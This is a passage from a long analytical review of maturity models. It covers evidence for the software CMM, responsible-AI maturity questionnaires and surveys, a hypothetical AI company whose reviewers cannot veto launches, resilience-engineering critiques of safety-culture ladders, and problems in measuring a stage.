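Early evidence for the CMM came mostly from case studies, and companies were more likely to supply these if they had a success to report. In *A systematic survey of CMM experience and results*, Herbsleb and Goldenson (1996) tried to get a more representative picture by surveying organizations that had used the model, and found that more mature organizations performed better. Both researchers worked at the institute that developed the CMM, and all the respondents had invested in it.

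In *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000) later used project records to study 30 software products from one large company. Products developed at higher maturity levels had better quality. The extra process took effort, but the researchers found that having fewer defects to fix saved more, so the products took less time and work overall.

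The most detailed study, *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2011), followed one company for twenty years as it built an inventory system of 7.7 million lines of code for one customer. The company rose from level 1 to level 3 over the first twelve years, fell to level 2 in the thirteenth, recovered the next year and finished at level 5. The researchers had records of 7,545 defects, 6,190 from development and 1,355 from after the software went into use. About 60 percent were severe, meaning that they crashed the system or stopped it from doing something important.

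Each additional maturity level lowered the chance that a development defect was severe by about 2.7 percentage points. For defects found in use, the published coefficient is over five times as large, which works out to roughly 14 points per level for an average project.

These are good data. Outside teams assessed the company's level, and the company and its customer checked each other's defect reports. The fall to level 2 also shows that a rating could go down. But the level mostly rose over time, as did the programmers' experience with this system, and the study's main equations do not adjust for time. They adjust for each project's size, complexity and clarity of requirements, and the equation for defects found in use also adjusts for the share of development defects that were severe. Some of the improvement might therefore have come from twenty years of practice, whatever the company's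 maturity level.

The share of severe defects can fall without their number falling, though the researchers cite earlier work in which total defects fell too. They also describe a different improvement program at Hewlett-Packard, which in nine years cut defects per amount of code by a factor of six but critical and serious defects by a factor of only two and a half.

In the study, process improvement helped large and complex projects more, and helped less when requirements were ambiguous. The second result makes sense because a disciplined team can still build the wrong thing if its specification is unclear.

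Agrawal and Chari looked at 37 projects in four organizations, all at level 5. Most of the factors researchers had expected to affect a project's effort, quality and duration had little influence there. This fits the claim that mature processes make results predictable. But the study included no projects from lower levels for comparison, so it can't show how much of this result was due to level 5.

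The evidence that higher maturity levels are associated with better software is stronger than DuPont's evidence for the Bradley Curve, because independent researchers published their methods and tested the model on individual defects. But most of it comes from large organizations building custom software for customers.

### Bach's objection and Curtis's reply

In *The Immaturity of CMM*, James Bach (1994) argued that the model couldn't explain the packaged PC software industry, where he worked as a process specialist at Borland. Companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Lotus rarely managed their requirements documents as formally as level 2 demands, so they were probably at level 1, the same level as any failed startup. Yet they were among the most innovative firms in the business. A government auditor had told Bach that IBM scored high, but IBM had badly mishandled a large air traffic control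 project.

Bach thought the CMM depended on "a trail of paper" and undervalued skilled people. He pointed out that no written procedure makes a mediocre chess player good, and that software problems are at least as hard as chess problems. He also described "level envy", in which a company works to raise its level and forgets to improve its software. He was willing to believe that the model suited government contracting, but he objected to its use as a general guide to improvement.

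Curtis replied that Bach was looking at the survivors. Most of the personal computer software companies of 1983 and 1984 had disappeared ten years later, and those that remained were notorious for late and faulty products. Some licensed their software for use at the customer's own risk.

Curtis's point about survivorship is fair, but he doesn't show that the failed companies would have lasted longer at level 2. They may have had worse products or less money. Bach's examples don't refute the CMM's main prediction, which is about defects and deadlines, because Microsoft's success was in sales. They do show that a company can prosper for years at level 1 if its customers put up with the bugs. Customers can't be relied on to punish a company for its low level when the harm falls on other people.

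Curtis said IBM officials had admitted that the project went wrong because they bypassed their own standard processes to meet an unrealistic schedule. This explanation is meant to defend the processes, but it undermines the rating, because the main reason for insisting on the lower levels first is that a mature organization keeps to its processes under pressure. If IBM had the high rating Bach heard about, the rating did not predict how IBM would act under pressure from a customer.

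Curtis conceded that level envy was a problem. In the early 1990s he had often heard executives promise "Level 5 by 1995!" He wrote that companies that chase a level prepare "canned" answers, and the assessment turns into an audit that no longer finds real problems. He blamed these companies rather than the model, and he attributed failed improvement programs to poor execution. That may be right in many cases, but explaining every failure this way would rule out any failure as evidence against the model.

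He was more persuasive about why nobody had run a controlled experiment. A company would have to volunteer for a placebo program, and its shareholders would object.

In *CMM vs. CMMI*, Royce supported the original model's spirit but thought too many people had misused and misinterpreted it. The institute replaced it in 2002 with a broader version, Capability Maturity Model Integration. Bach also softened a little in a 1999 postscript, where he called the CMM's list of issues "useful and benign" and said the trouble began when companies adopted it as a philosophy.

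### Maturity models for responsible AI

"Responsible AI" usually refers to the fairness, privacy, reliability and security of AI systems and to the way a company manages them. Technology and consulting firms wrote most of the early maturity models for it. Microsoft's, published in 2023, has five stages called latent, emerging, developing, realizing and leading.

In *Evolving AI Risk Management*, Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) criticize maturity models for assuming that all organizations develop in the same order. Microsoft's model places senior managers' support last, which may be accurate for a huge corporation. In a small company, the founder often starts the effort, so that support comes first. Other models place written policies before practice, and a startup told the researchers that it would look immature because it had not written down what it already did.

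They also object to companies defining good AI governance for themselves while lobbying governments on how to regulate AI. They built their own model on the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The framework is voluntary and has four parts: mapping risks, measuring them, managing them, and governing the whole effort.

Their questionnaire has about 60 statements in nine topics, such as "We regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues related to this AI system". An evaluator rates each statement or topic as low, medium or high on three metrics:

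- *coverage*: how many of NIST's recommended activities the company carries out
- *robustness*: whether it does so regularly, with trained staff, enough resources and company-wide policies
- *input diversity*: whether it consults a wide range of people inside and outside the company.

Low counts as 1 point, medium as 2 and high as 3. A total of 3 points gives a score of 1, 4 or 5 points give 2, 6 or 7 give 3, 8 give 4, and 9 give 5. The evaluator can then average the scores for each part of the framework. The model sets no order in which the scores should rise, so it retains the idea that companies differ but not that they develop in sequence.

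To illustrate, the researchers scored two companies on how they measure risk, using one public document for each. Duolingo's 18-page standards for its English test were rated high on coverage, medium on robustness and low on input diversity, for a total of 6 points and a score of 3. A short OpenAI web page received a 1. These scores reflect the document at least as much as the company, because an organization may do far more or far less than it publishes.

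Dotan and colleagues expect evaluators' judgments to vary widely, and call this subjectivity "a feature, not a bug" because the model is meant to get people to give reasons. They also warn that companies could use the model for ethics washing, since it scores what a company does about risk, not whether its systems cause less harm.

The finding about ambiguous requirements in Harter and colleagues' defect study is a further reason for caution. An inventory program is correct if it reports the right stock, but it's much harder to write down what makes a chatbot fair or safe, so good process may achieve less for chatbots.

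### A survey of 1,000 companies

Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024) applied a maturity model on a much larger scale in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*. In early 2024, the team, from Stanford and the consultancy Accenture, surveyed senior executives at 1,000 companies that each had yearly revenue of at least $500 million. The model has two scales, both from 0 to 100.

*Organizational maturity* covers eight components, including risk management, monitoring, training and support from leadership. Respondents choose one of five descriptions for each, worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, and the score is the average. For training, the descriptions range from the company offering none to it giving staff continuing training for their own roles.

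*Operational maturity* covers specific safeguards, such as bias mitigation and defenses against attacks. Each safeguard scores 100 if the company has fully put it into operation and 0 otherwise, and the company's operational score is again the average.

Scores up to 12.5 are level 1 and scores from 87.5 are level 5, with three bands of 25 points between them. The levels have almost the same names as the CMM's, but averaging lets high scores on some components make up for a low score on another. Suppose a company scores 100 on seven components and 0 on the eighth because it doesn't monitor its AI systems. Its average is 700 ÷ 8 = 87.5, on the border between levels 4 and 5. Under the CMM's rule, the company would be at level 1 if every level above the first required monitoring.

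| | Organizational maturity | Operational maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Companies at level 5 | 9% | 0.8% |
| Typical result | Level 4 is the most common | Average score of about 35, which is level 2 |

No company reached level 5 on both scales. Reuel and colleagues conclude that companies are better at planning than at carrying out their plans, and may look more prepared than they are.

That is probably true. Dotan and colleagues cite an earlier count in which 76 percent of large companies had made AI ethics commitments, hired staff for the subject or spoken publicly about it, while only 9 percent documented their data and models and 2 percent kept a log of incidents. But the scoring exaggerates the gap. A company halfway through introducing everything could score 50 on the organizational scale, which counts partial progress, and 0 on the operational scale, which doesn't.

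The operational scale also favors companies that see few risks, because respondents answer only about safeguards against risks they consider relevant. A company that sees privacy as its only risk and has every privacy safeguard scores 100. Companies that named more risks scored lower. Reuel and colleagues suggest this is because more risks make the work harder, but a company might also score lower just because it was more honest about its risks.

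All the answers came from executives describing their own companies, and nobody checked what they said against records. The researchers acknowledge that respondents may have wanted to look good.

### A company that can't stop a launch

Suppose an AI company has a risk register, trained staff, outside advisers and a thorough test report for every model. Its safety team reviews each launch and writes a recommendation. The head of product then decides and can ignore the recommendation. So far every model has passed its tests, so the safety team and the head of product have never disagreed.

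This company does very well on Dotan and colleagues' questionnaire. One statement is about evaluating whether deployment should proceed, which the company does every time. Another is about taking a system offline if serious issues come up, and the company has a written plan for that, which it has never had to use.

A strict evaluator might still give both statements the lowest score. They are two of the 24 statements in the "manage" part of the framework. If the other 22 all score 5, the company's most dangerous weakness lowers its average by a third of a point, to (22 × 5 + 2 × 1) ÷ 24, or about 4.7 out of 5.

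It would score at least as well on Reuel and colleagues' scales. Their descriptions of mature risk mitigation include "clear stage gates", but don't specify who can keep a gate closed. The company would get full marks for attacking its model to find weaknesses if it did so routinely, whatever the attackers found. It could reach level 5 on both scales, which none of the 1,000 companies in the survey did.

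An evaluator would have to ask about decisions, and look for records that the company didn't write for evaluators:

| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Who can stop a launch, and who can overrule them? | Written authority, minutes of launch meetings |
| When did a review last delay or cancel a launch? | Planned and actual release dates |
| When a model last missed a safety threshold, did the launch wait or did the threshold change? | Dated versions of the threshold, signed exceptions |
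| Which steps did the company skip before its most rushed launch? | Dates of test results compared with the launch date |
| What happened to the last person who recommended a delay? | Private interviews, later promotions |

A company's answer that it has never delayed a launch is hard to interpret without knowing how many models it has launched. If a sound review would delay one model in ten, a company with five launches has a 59 percent chance of never having delayed one. After 30 launches the chance is only about 4 percent, and the evaluator should suspect that the review doesn't affect launch decisions.

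The CMM's strict rule would help here. If the power to stop a launch were a requirement for level 2, no amount of documentation could make up for its absence. Companies would then presumably write a policy that gives someone a veto, so the evaluator would still have to check whether that person has ever used it.

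## The case against linear maturity from resilience engineering and Safety-II

When Shell's incident rates leveled off, Hudson concluded that the company needed to work on its culture. Other researchers saw similar plateaus and blamed the way organizations manage safety. Dekker and Pitzer (2015) think safety departments and the safety profession have become part of the reason progress has stalled. Their list of safety management "myths" includes the beliefs that compliance is the key to safety and that safety is an organization's highest priority. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, call improvement in healthcare "glacially slow" despite decades of investment.

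Resilience engineering is a school of safety research that studies how organizations adapt to changing and unexpected conditions. Erik Hollnagel, one of its founders, calls the usual view of safety Safety-I, in which an organization is safe if few things go wrong. In his own view, Safety-II, safety is the ability to make things go right under varying conditions. If a hospital gives 10,000 doses of a drug in a year and gets five wrong, a Safety-I investigator studies the five errors, while a Safety-II researcher also studies how nurses got the other 9,995 right, including on nights when the pharmacy was closed.

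Researchers in or close to this school have raised several objections that are relevant to ladders. Most are criticisms of the idea of safety culture in general, and only some are explicitly about ladders.

### Safety under changing pressure

Resilience engineers doubt that an organization can reach a level of safety and then keep it, as the idea of a stage implies. In their view, people keep work safe by adjusting to conditions that nobody planned for, and those conditions keep changing as staff leave, orders rise and equipment wears out. A maturity rating therefore reflects how well an organization coped with the conditions at the time, and may be a poor guide to how it will cope later.

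This is a good reason to distrust old ratings, but a recent rating can still be meaningful. A doctor can measure a runner's fitness today even though the runner will lose it without continued running.

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen had already described how changing pressures make an organization less safe. He pictures people at work as moving in a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first the company goes broke, beyond the second the workload is more than people will accept, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Inside the boundaries, people are free to vary how they do the job, and they constantly do. Managers push them away from the economic boundary by asking for lower costs, and workers look for methods that take less effort. Both pressures move the work towards the boundary of safe operation.

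People may not notice how close they are to an accident, because a hazardous system usually has several safeguards. If someone skips one check, nothing happens as long as the other safeguards hold. One person's safety margin also depends on what people in other departments have already skipped.

Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, and Hudson uses the ferry's owner to illustrate the pathological stage. Rasmussen traces the accident to decisions in ship design, harbor design, cargo handling, passenger management, scheduling and ship operation. Trucks carried excess loads, the ship carried too many passengers, and managers moved it to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different docking procedure. People in each department were trying to save time or money, and they could not easily see how their choices would combine with those of other departments. If Rasmussen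 is right, a ferry company could have the same accident without the indifference to safety that defines Hudson's bottom stage.

The *Challenger* space shuttle, which exploded in 1986, is a better-documented case. Teemu Reiman and Carl Rollenhagen, who have written several critiques of safety culture, summarize the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of it in their 2017 handbook chapter on the topic. Vaughan found that NASA employees followed the rules and considered safety a priority. They saw schedule pressure as a workload issue unrelated to safety. But over several years they came to accept small deviations as normal, and each one made the next easier to accept.

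Rasmussen's account predicts movement in both directions. A safety campaign creates a "counter gradient", a push away from the boundary, but only while it continues. If pressure for speed cuts a plant's safety margin by 2 points a month and a campaign adds 3, the margin is 12 points wider after a year. If managers then end the campaign, the margin is back where it started six months later, even if nobody has changed their mind about safety. Because Rasmussen treats decline as the default, he has to explain why a plant holds its position, whereas a ladder model needs a special explanation for decline, such as Hudson's account of reversion after success.

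Nobody measures margins in points, which makes his account hard to test. A defender can attribute any decline at a plant to stronger cost pressure and any improvement to a stronger campaign. Researchers would have to measure the pressures first, for example through budget cuts and overtime, and then see which plants got worse. A computer simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift, which shows that the account is coherent but not that real companies behave this way.

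### Conflict behind a single rating

A company contains groups with different work, interests and power, and they may disagree about safety. Placing the whole company at a single stage implies that everyone treats safety the same way, which hides any such disagreement.

Henriqson, Schuler and colleagues (2014), in *The constitution and effects of safety culture as an object*, make this argument using Michel Foucault's work on how accepted knowledge gives some people power over others. They call Hudson's and the IAEA's stages stereotypes for comparing organizations. In their view, talk of safety culture assumes that everyone holds the same values, and so it silences conflicts. They cite a workplace study in which Richter and Koch found three distinct cultures. Managers there stressed machining time and waste on some occasions and safety on others.

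Reiman and Rollenhagen add that people in a very uniform culture can stop noticing its weaknesses, and that disagreement can make an organization safer. They write that where managers are not committed to safety, disobedience and whistleblowing could be signs of a good safety culture lower in the organization. If a plant's managers ignored a cracked weld and its welders reported it to the regulator, an average score would describe neither group, as with the doctors and receptionists who rated their practice differently.

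The objection is strong against a single rating for a whole company, but weaker against the ladder itself. In the workshops at Dalmeny and with the Manchester framework, people used a ladder to find where they disagreed. Henriqson and colleagues also rely mainly on guidance documents and earlier research, so they show how managers could use the concept to silence people, but not how often this happens.

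Roberts, Kelsey and colleagues (2012), in *Health and safety maturity in project business cultures*, questioned linear maturity in a close study of seven project-based businesses. The businesses varied in their cultures and safety practices, and many of the practices came from habit and intuition. Health and safety was not the businesses' top priority. Good performance was associated with practices that fitted a business's existing culture, not with pursuing a "safety culture".

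If that holds more widely, no single top level can be right for every company. A firm of independent-minded specialists might do better with short checks of their own design than with a ladder's recommended team meetings. But the study covers only seven cases, a limitation that Roberts and colleagues acknowledge. It also compares companies with one another, so it can't rule out that each company develops through the stages in order. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against a single ideal than against a sequence.

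### More rules on the way up

The argument about bureaucracy has more steps:

1. A company climbs the middle of the ladder largely by adding procedures, audits and records.
2. It rarely removes them later.
3. People need time and discretion to deal with unexpected events.
4. Rules and paperwork use up that time and restrict that discretion.
5. So climbing the ladder can make a company worse at dealing with the unexpected.

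The third step is easy to accept. Rasmussen points out that civil servants can strike by following their rules to the letter, and that even nuclear plant operators repeatedly modify their instructions, often for sensible reasons. In *Safety II professionals*, Provan, David Woods (another founder of resilience engineering) and colleagues distinguish two ways of managing safety, centralized control and "guided adaptability".

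The fourth step is true of some rules. A form that nobody reads takes time away from the job, but a good emergency procedure saves time when people have the least to spare. Sidney Dekker argues in *The Safety Anarchist* that much of the paperwork is now less about workers' safety than about their employers' liability. If so, companies have a reason to keep forms that don't prevent injuries.

*How deregulation can become overregulation* gives some evidence for the second step. Workers in Norwegian fish farming and coastal transport said that internal rules had grown rapidly and that many did not fit their work. The researchers attribute this growth to the wish to make work easy to audit, to managers' fear of liability, and to the way auditors work. Norwegian law left the details to the companies, much as Hudson's "goal-setting" regulation would, and the companies wrote detailed rules for themselves.

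That fits poorly with Hudson's expectation that such regulation would help companies get past the calculative stage. But it doesn't show that ladders cause bureaucracy, since companies would face audits and lawsuits even without a ladder. The study is also about what workers experienced, and paperwork can irritate a crew without putting it in more danger.

Hudson shares much of the critics' dislike of bureaucracy and thinks generative companies often have to drop some of their systems. He and the critics disagree about whether companies can be expected to do so. A company that builds a large safety department to reach the calculative stage also creates a group of people whose jobs depend on the company staying at that stage.

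### Culture and the design of the plant

Procedures are quick and cheap to write, as Henriqson and colleagues note, while a new reactor or refinery unit is slow and expensive to build. If managers can describe an accident as a failure of culture, they may therefore choose a campaign over a redesign. Reiman and Rollenhagen say organizations sometimes use safety culture as an "excuse" for not dealing with problems in their technology. In *Does the concept of safety culture help or hinder systems thinking* (2014), they trace the problem to theory, arguing that safety culture never became integrated with engineering because its models start from people and organizations and treat technology as secondary.

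The Chernobyl accident, which gave the field its name, supports the resilience engineering argument. In 1986, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group found the root cause of the accident in "the so-called human element" and called for a nuclear safety culture. But when the operators tried to shut the reactor down by lowering the control rods, its power surged because the design was unstable. The group revised its account in 1992. The chief engineer turned out to have approved some of the supposed violations, and no procedure had existed for some of the operators' other actions.

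Reiman and Rollenhagen think the new information made poor safety culture an even more reasonable explanation, because it also showed that designers, operators and regulators had communicated badly. That seems right, but this culture was shared across organisations rather than confined to a control room, and a workshop for the plant's staff would not have reached the designers.

Reiman and Rollenhagen also describe a case in which culture and design both contributed to safety. Japan's Onagawa nuclear plant was the closest to the epicenter of the March 2011 earthquake. When its owner, Tohoku Electric, planned the plant in the 1960s, it estimated that tsunamis in the region averaged about 3 meters, but it chose a site 14.8 meters above sea level. The 2011 tsunami reached 14.3 meters there, and all three reactors shut down safely. Reiman and Rollenhagen give some of the credit to Yanosuke Hirai,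 a vice president who insisted on protection against natural disasters. If they are right, a good safety culture can produce a safer design. But once the plant was on high ground, that protection no longer depended on anyone's attitude and could not erode when Hirai left.

Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2014) ask researchers to keep culture, meaning beliefs, norms and values, separate from behavior and organizational structure. Maturity ladders mix all three. If generous spending on maintenance is part of the description of the proactive stage, an assessor can't then cite a company's proactive culture as the reason it spends generously.

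### Progress without a mechanism

Goncalves Filho and Waterson criticize maturity models for implying that organizations advance steadily from low levels of safety to the best possible state. They compare this to "Whig" history, which presents the past as inevitable progress towards liberty and enlightenment. They write that what employees believe about safety can grow, fade or relapse within a short time, depending on factors such as workload, resources and politics.

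They also found that few of the publications they reviewed stated a theory. A series of stages implies that something moves an organization from one stage to the next. If nobody says what that is, the model can't predict which organizations will move, how fast, or what would stop them.

This is fair to most of the models, but less so to Hudson's. His 14 steps describe how a company makes a single move from one stage to the next, and in a later talk, *Moving up the Culture Ladder*, he explains why the moves should come in order. A company leaving the pathological stage puts safety systems in place. It then has to put them into operation to become calculative, make them effective to become proactive, and make them permanent to become generative. He gives the example of a national accident investigation bureau's confidential reporting system for aviation, which passed its audit but received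 only two reports in its first year.

The sequence improves on his earlier argument for climbing in order. It is almost true by definition, because nobody can operate a system that doesn't exist, or find out whether it is effective before using it. Like the earlier argument, it applies to systems rather than attitudes, and to each system separately. A refinery may have run its incident database for twenty years and still have no system for checking contractors. The steps can also be very short, because a well-designed reporting line could be effective in its first week.

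### Four abilities instead of five stages

Hollnagel's alternative is to assess four abilities that he thinks any resilient organization needs. His tool for this is the Resilience Analysis Grid. Here is how it might apply to a hospital's emergency department:

| Ability | What the organization knows | Question for the department |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | What to do | If 30 injured people arrive at once, how soon can staff free up beds? |
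| Monitor | What to look for | Who notices that waiting times are rising, and when? |
| Learn | What has happened | Do staff study busy nights that went well, or only the ones that went badly? |
| Anticipate | What to expect | Has anyone planned for the closure of the nearest other hospital? |

To use Hollnagel's grid, assessors write questions to suit the organization, rate the answers on a scale from missing to excellent, and plot the results. Hollnagel intends the organization to compare the plot with its own earlier ones. The grid has no stages or fixed order, and the right balance of abilities depends on the work. A fire brigade, for instance, needs above all to respond well.

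The grid avoids the objection to linear progress, but it could easily become a maturity scale. Its ratings already rank departments from "missing" to "excellent", and a manager with four ratings will want to average them. Suppose one department scores 5, 5, 1 and 1 out of 5, and another scores 3 on everything. Both average 3, although the first copes superbly with a crowded night but repeats last winter's mistakes, while the second is mediocre throughout. If a regulator published the averages, departments would have the same reason to inflate them as wards that rate themselves on the Manchester framework.

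The abilities also resemble the ladder's stages. An organization that can only respond sounds reactive, one that monitors a lot of data sounds calculative, and one that anticipates sounds proactive. A consultant could easily arrange them in that order. Two of the other objections apply to the grid too, since a rating for a whole department can hide disagreement between its doctors and nurses, and the ratings depend on how people answer a questionnaire. The grid's advantage is that a manager can work on a weak score in learning without assuming that the abilities must develop in a fixed order.

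### Snakes, footprints and the edge

Hudson does not accept that his ladder implies steady progress. In a talk published by Safe Work Australia, he says it "has snakes", and the agency compares his account to the board game snakes and ladders. One of his examples is a sewage works in Massachusetts that had reached the top of the ladder. Because it was doing well, senior managers stopped paying attention to it, and it ended up pumping raw sewage into the sea near Boston.

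In *Risk and profitability*, he also compares an organization's position to a footprint rather than a single point, typically with the heel in the reactive stage, most of the weight in the calculative and the toes in the proactive. People in one part of the footprint may be getting better while those in another are getting worse.

These replies answer the criticism that maturity models assume steady progress, but they also weaken the theory. If an organization can be at three stages at once and can fall from the top stage to the bottom, the stages are ordered only for upward movement. The board game comparison fits even that claim poorly, because the game's ladders let a player skip several rows.

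The footprint also deals with differences between departments better than with conflicts between people with more power and people with less. Hudson describes an advanced Australian coal mine whose new foreign owner ordered it to replace its processes with the owner's own, which had produced worse results elsewhere. The miners quietly carried on as before. Hudson presents this as a story about a strong culture, but it is also an example of the useful disobedience that Reiman and Rollenhagen have in mind, and an assessor who looked only at the official processes would have missed it.

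Hudson has a better answer to the objection that safety isn't a state. In his model, a generative organization has "chronic unease", so the top of the ladder is a continuing activity. This brings him close to the resilience engineers, but it makes the top stage hard to certify, because a company that celebrates reaching it gives an assessor some reason to doubt that it has.

Hudson's account of generative organizations overlaps with resilience engineering and Safety-II in other ways too. He equates these organizations with high reliability organizations, and *Safety III* (2026), a paper in favor of systems engineering, groups high reliability theory with Safety-II as the opposite of its own approach. Hudson also says managers of generative organizations leave decisions to the people who know the work, which sounds much like guided adaptability. He thinks advanced companies can make money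 close to "the edge" because they know where it is. Rasmussen had similarly written that working close to a known boundary may be safer than keeping a wide margin that erodes unpredictably.

Rasmussen and Hudson differ on how people learn where the limits of safe operation are. Rasmussen would identify the boundary of each hazardous process, make it visible to the people doing the work and let them practice coping with it. Hudson expects a company to acquire that knowledge as it climbs the ladder. But a company can install a gauge that shows operators how close a tank is to overflowing before it reaches the proactive stage. Hudson's replies therefore do least to answer the objection about design, since people can't learn from unease or a footprint that a relief valve is too small. The objection to a fixed order also stands, while the one about bureaucracy holds mainly as a warning about the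 middle of the ladder.

### Evidence for Safety-II

Safety-II also has critics. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, objects that what Hollnagel calls Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. If she is right, part of Safety-II's appeal comes from comparing it with a practice that hardly exists. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, criticizes resilience engineering, Safety-II and two related movements as a single "New-View".

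Critics of maturity ladders ask for a mechanism and proof of results, and it's reasonable to ask the same of resilience engineering. It has a plausible mechanism in Rasmussen's drift and in the way people adapt. Its evidence is largely case studies, which are good at showing that workers depart from procedures and that this often helps, but are weaker evidence that adopting Safety-II reduces accidents. Testing that would require comparing similar sites that do and don't use it, with someone independent counting the injuries and leaks.

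Safety-II is also in tension with the idea of drift. Hollnagel values the adjustments that make work succeed, but in Rasmussen's account, ordinary adjustments of this kind also move an organization towards an accident. A nurse who borrows a dose from another patient's drawer when the pharmacy is closed has made things go right that night. If everyone on the ward starts doing it, sooner or later a patient will miss a dose. The ward therefore needs both the ability to adapt and a way to tell which adjustments are reducing its safety margin.

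Counting what goes right won't reveal that. If the hospital's correct doses rise from 9,995 to 9,997, its errors have fallen from five to three, and the two figures contain the same information. Safety-II researchers can learn more by watching how nurses work, but they will probably have to count errors to find out whether patients are safer.

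## Whether a culture stage can be measured

To place a refinery on a ladder, an assessor needs a reliable tool, meaning one that gives the same stage twice if nothing at the refinery has changed. The tool must also be valid, meaning that the stage reflects how the refinery treats safety and not, for example, how much its staff like their manager. A tool can be reliable without being valid. For example, a count of the safety posters on the walls would be very consistent but might not reflect how the refinery treats safety.

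Hudson's ladder has detailed descriptors that its developers drew from interviews with oil executives. They originally presented these descriptors as a framework for understanding how safety cultures develop, not as a measuring tool. Other people later added questionnaires and scores.

### Whether the descriptors belong together

In their 2006 test of the ladder on employees, Hudson and colleagues split the descriptors into single statements and put them in a questionnaire about the employees' own organization. They analyzed the answers using principal components analysis, which finds groups of statements that people answer alike. If the stages are distinct, someone who agrees with one calculative statement should tend to agree with the other calculative ones, and less with the reactive or proactive ones.

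The statements for each stage were generally consistent with each other, but the groups gave only partial support for five separate stages. Employees mostly associated good features with other good features, and bad with bad. This pattern would appear if culture varied along a scale from bad to good, even if the stages in between were only convenient divisions of it. It would also appear if contented employees agreed with any positive statement. Hudson and colleagues wrote that the framework needed more research.

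Grouping statements also can't show which group ranks higher. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, describe a more direct check they made before surveying a helicopter squadron of the Royal Netherlands Air Force. They wrote five descriptions for each of 28 items, put each item's descriptions on cards in an envelope, and asked four other researchers to sort the cards from the least to the most developed culture. The team changed a few wordings after discussing the results.

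Asking researchers to put five cards describing the culture stages in order is a good test of the wording, because someone sorting at random would get them all right only about once in 120 tries. But the researchers may already know the ladder, and anyone can rank descriptions from bad to good without knowing whether real companies match them.

The dimensions are no more settled than the stages. In *Validating a Safety Culture Instrument*, Harris turned an existing framework into a survey and analyzed more than 800 replies, mostly from managers at an oil and gas services company who had just finished a two-day training session. The answers formed three groups. In *Assessing safety culture*, Wright, Canham and Watson (2017) report on questionnaires that their consultancy developed with the defense company BAE Systems. They started with ten elements of safety culture, but most of the questions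 fell into a single group, and the grouping changed somewhat from one assessment to the next. As with the IAEA's ten traits, the separate ratings may add little to a single overall rating.

### How often anyone has checked

Most developers of culture ladders have tested them little or not at all. Of the 41 publications that Goncalves Filho and Waterson reviewed, 18 reported no check of reliability or validity. Eleven reported some check of reliability. Fourteen reported checking whether the model's content matched other measures of safety and whether employees recognized their organization in it. Only four reported testing whether the model's parts were related as the theory predicts, and only two reported testing whether parts that should be distinct were distinct.

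One publication, a 2007 project by Mark Fleming, reported reliability and all four kinds of validity. Fleming based his tool on site audits because he wanted an alternative to questionnaires.

Even the 11 reliability checks are weaker than they sound. Developers usually calculate Cronbach's alpha, a number that shows how closely the answers to a set of questions go together. In its standardized form it is

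α = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between them. With five questions and an average correlation of 0.3, alpha is 0.68. With 20 questions that are no better related, it is 0.90. A developer can therefore raise alpha by asking more questions of the same kind. And because everyone answers only once, alpha can't show whether the site would get the same stage next month, or from a different assessor. Goncalves Filho and Waterson name this as a key weakness of maturity models, since a result from one occasion may not be repeatable on another.

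A questionnaire can have a respectable Cronbach's alpha even when its answers are spread across every stage. In *Safety Culture Maturity in Petrochemical Companies in Brazil*, Goncalves Filho, Andrade and Marinho asked 147 employees of 15 neighboring companies 22 questions, each with up to five answers that stood for the stages. Alpha ranged from 0.62 to 0.83 across the five dimensions. For every dimension, at least three quarters of the answers were in the top two stages, but some were in each of the lower stages.

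Goncalves Filho and colleagues considered the spread of answers consistent with the theory, because safety culture doesn't develop at the same speed in all companies and dimensions. That may be right, but they pooled the answers from all 15 companies, so the spread could also come from employees of the same company who disagreed or read the question differently. They admit that the statements may not reflect the stages they were designed to measure. To check, they write, researchers would need to assess each dimension by an independent method and compare the stages with the companies' safety records.

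More recent models have a similar record. Curti and colleagues found 12 new or adapted models in studies from 2021 to early 2024. Five had been tested for reliability, and two of those had also been through validation. *Safety culture maturity measurement methods* (Ayob, Che Hassan and Hamid, 2022) reviewed 29 articles and found that each industry chose its own way to develop or adapt a model. The same label, such as "proactive", may therefore describe cultures with little in common when it is applied to a mine and a hospital.

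None of this proves that the ladders measure badly, since an untested ladder may still be accurate. A team that only wants to start a discussion can use an untested ladder, but a company that publishes its stage in an annual report needs one that has been tested.

### Turning answers into a stage

Suppose company A scores 3 on all ten dimensions of a five-stage ladder, and company B scores 1 on five of them and 5 on the other five. The last column of this table shows what happens if B then raises one of its weak dimensions from 1 to 5.

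| Rule for the overall stage | Company A | Company B | Company B, one dimension better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten scores | 3 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Every lower stage must be met on every dimension | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Most frequent score | 3 | Tie between 1 and 5 | 5 |

The average hides the difference between the two companies, and it would also hide differences between departments rated on Hollnagel's grid. After one improvement, B could be at the bottom, near the middle or at the top of the ladder.

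Published tools use all three rules. Curti and colleagues list a study of Chinese building projects that averages the answers and assigns the stage whose interval contains the result, and one of an Iranian drilling company that takes the stage people chose most often. In other studies they list, assessors judge which description fits. The Canadian hospital survey required 66 percent of answers to reach a stage. If B's ten dimensions were ten answers, B would be at stage 1 with six strong dimensions and at stage 5 with seven, so it would seem to have skipped the three stages in between.

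Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues used the most frequent answer rather than the mean because, they argue, a culture consists of what most of its members share, and a mean might describe nobody. They make an exception for groups in which a powerful minority shapes the culture. But the most frequent answer need not be a majority, and the next most frequent can describe a very different culture. In the squadron, 42 percent of respondents thought they could decide for themselves whether to fly a risky training mission. Another 26 percent thought they could in principle but that nobody ever did.

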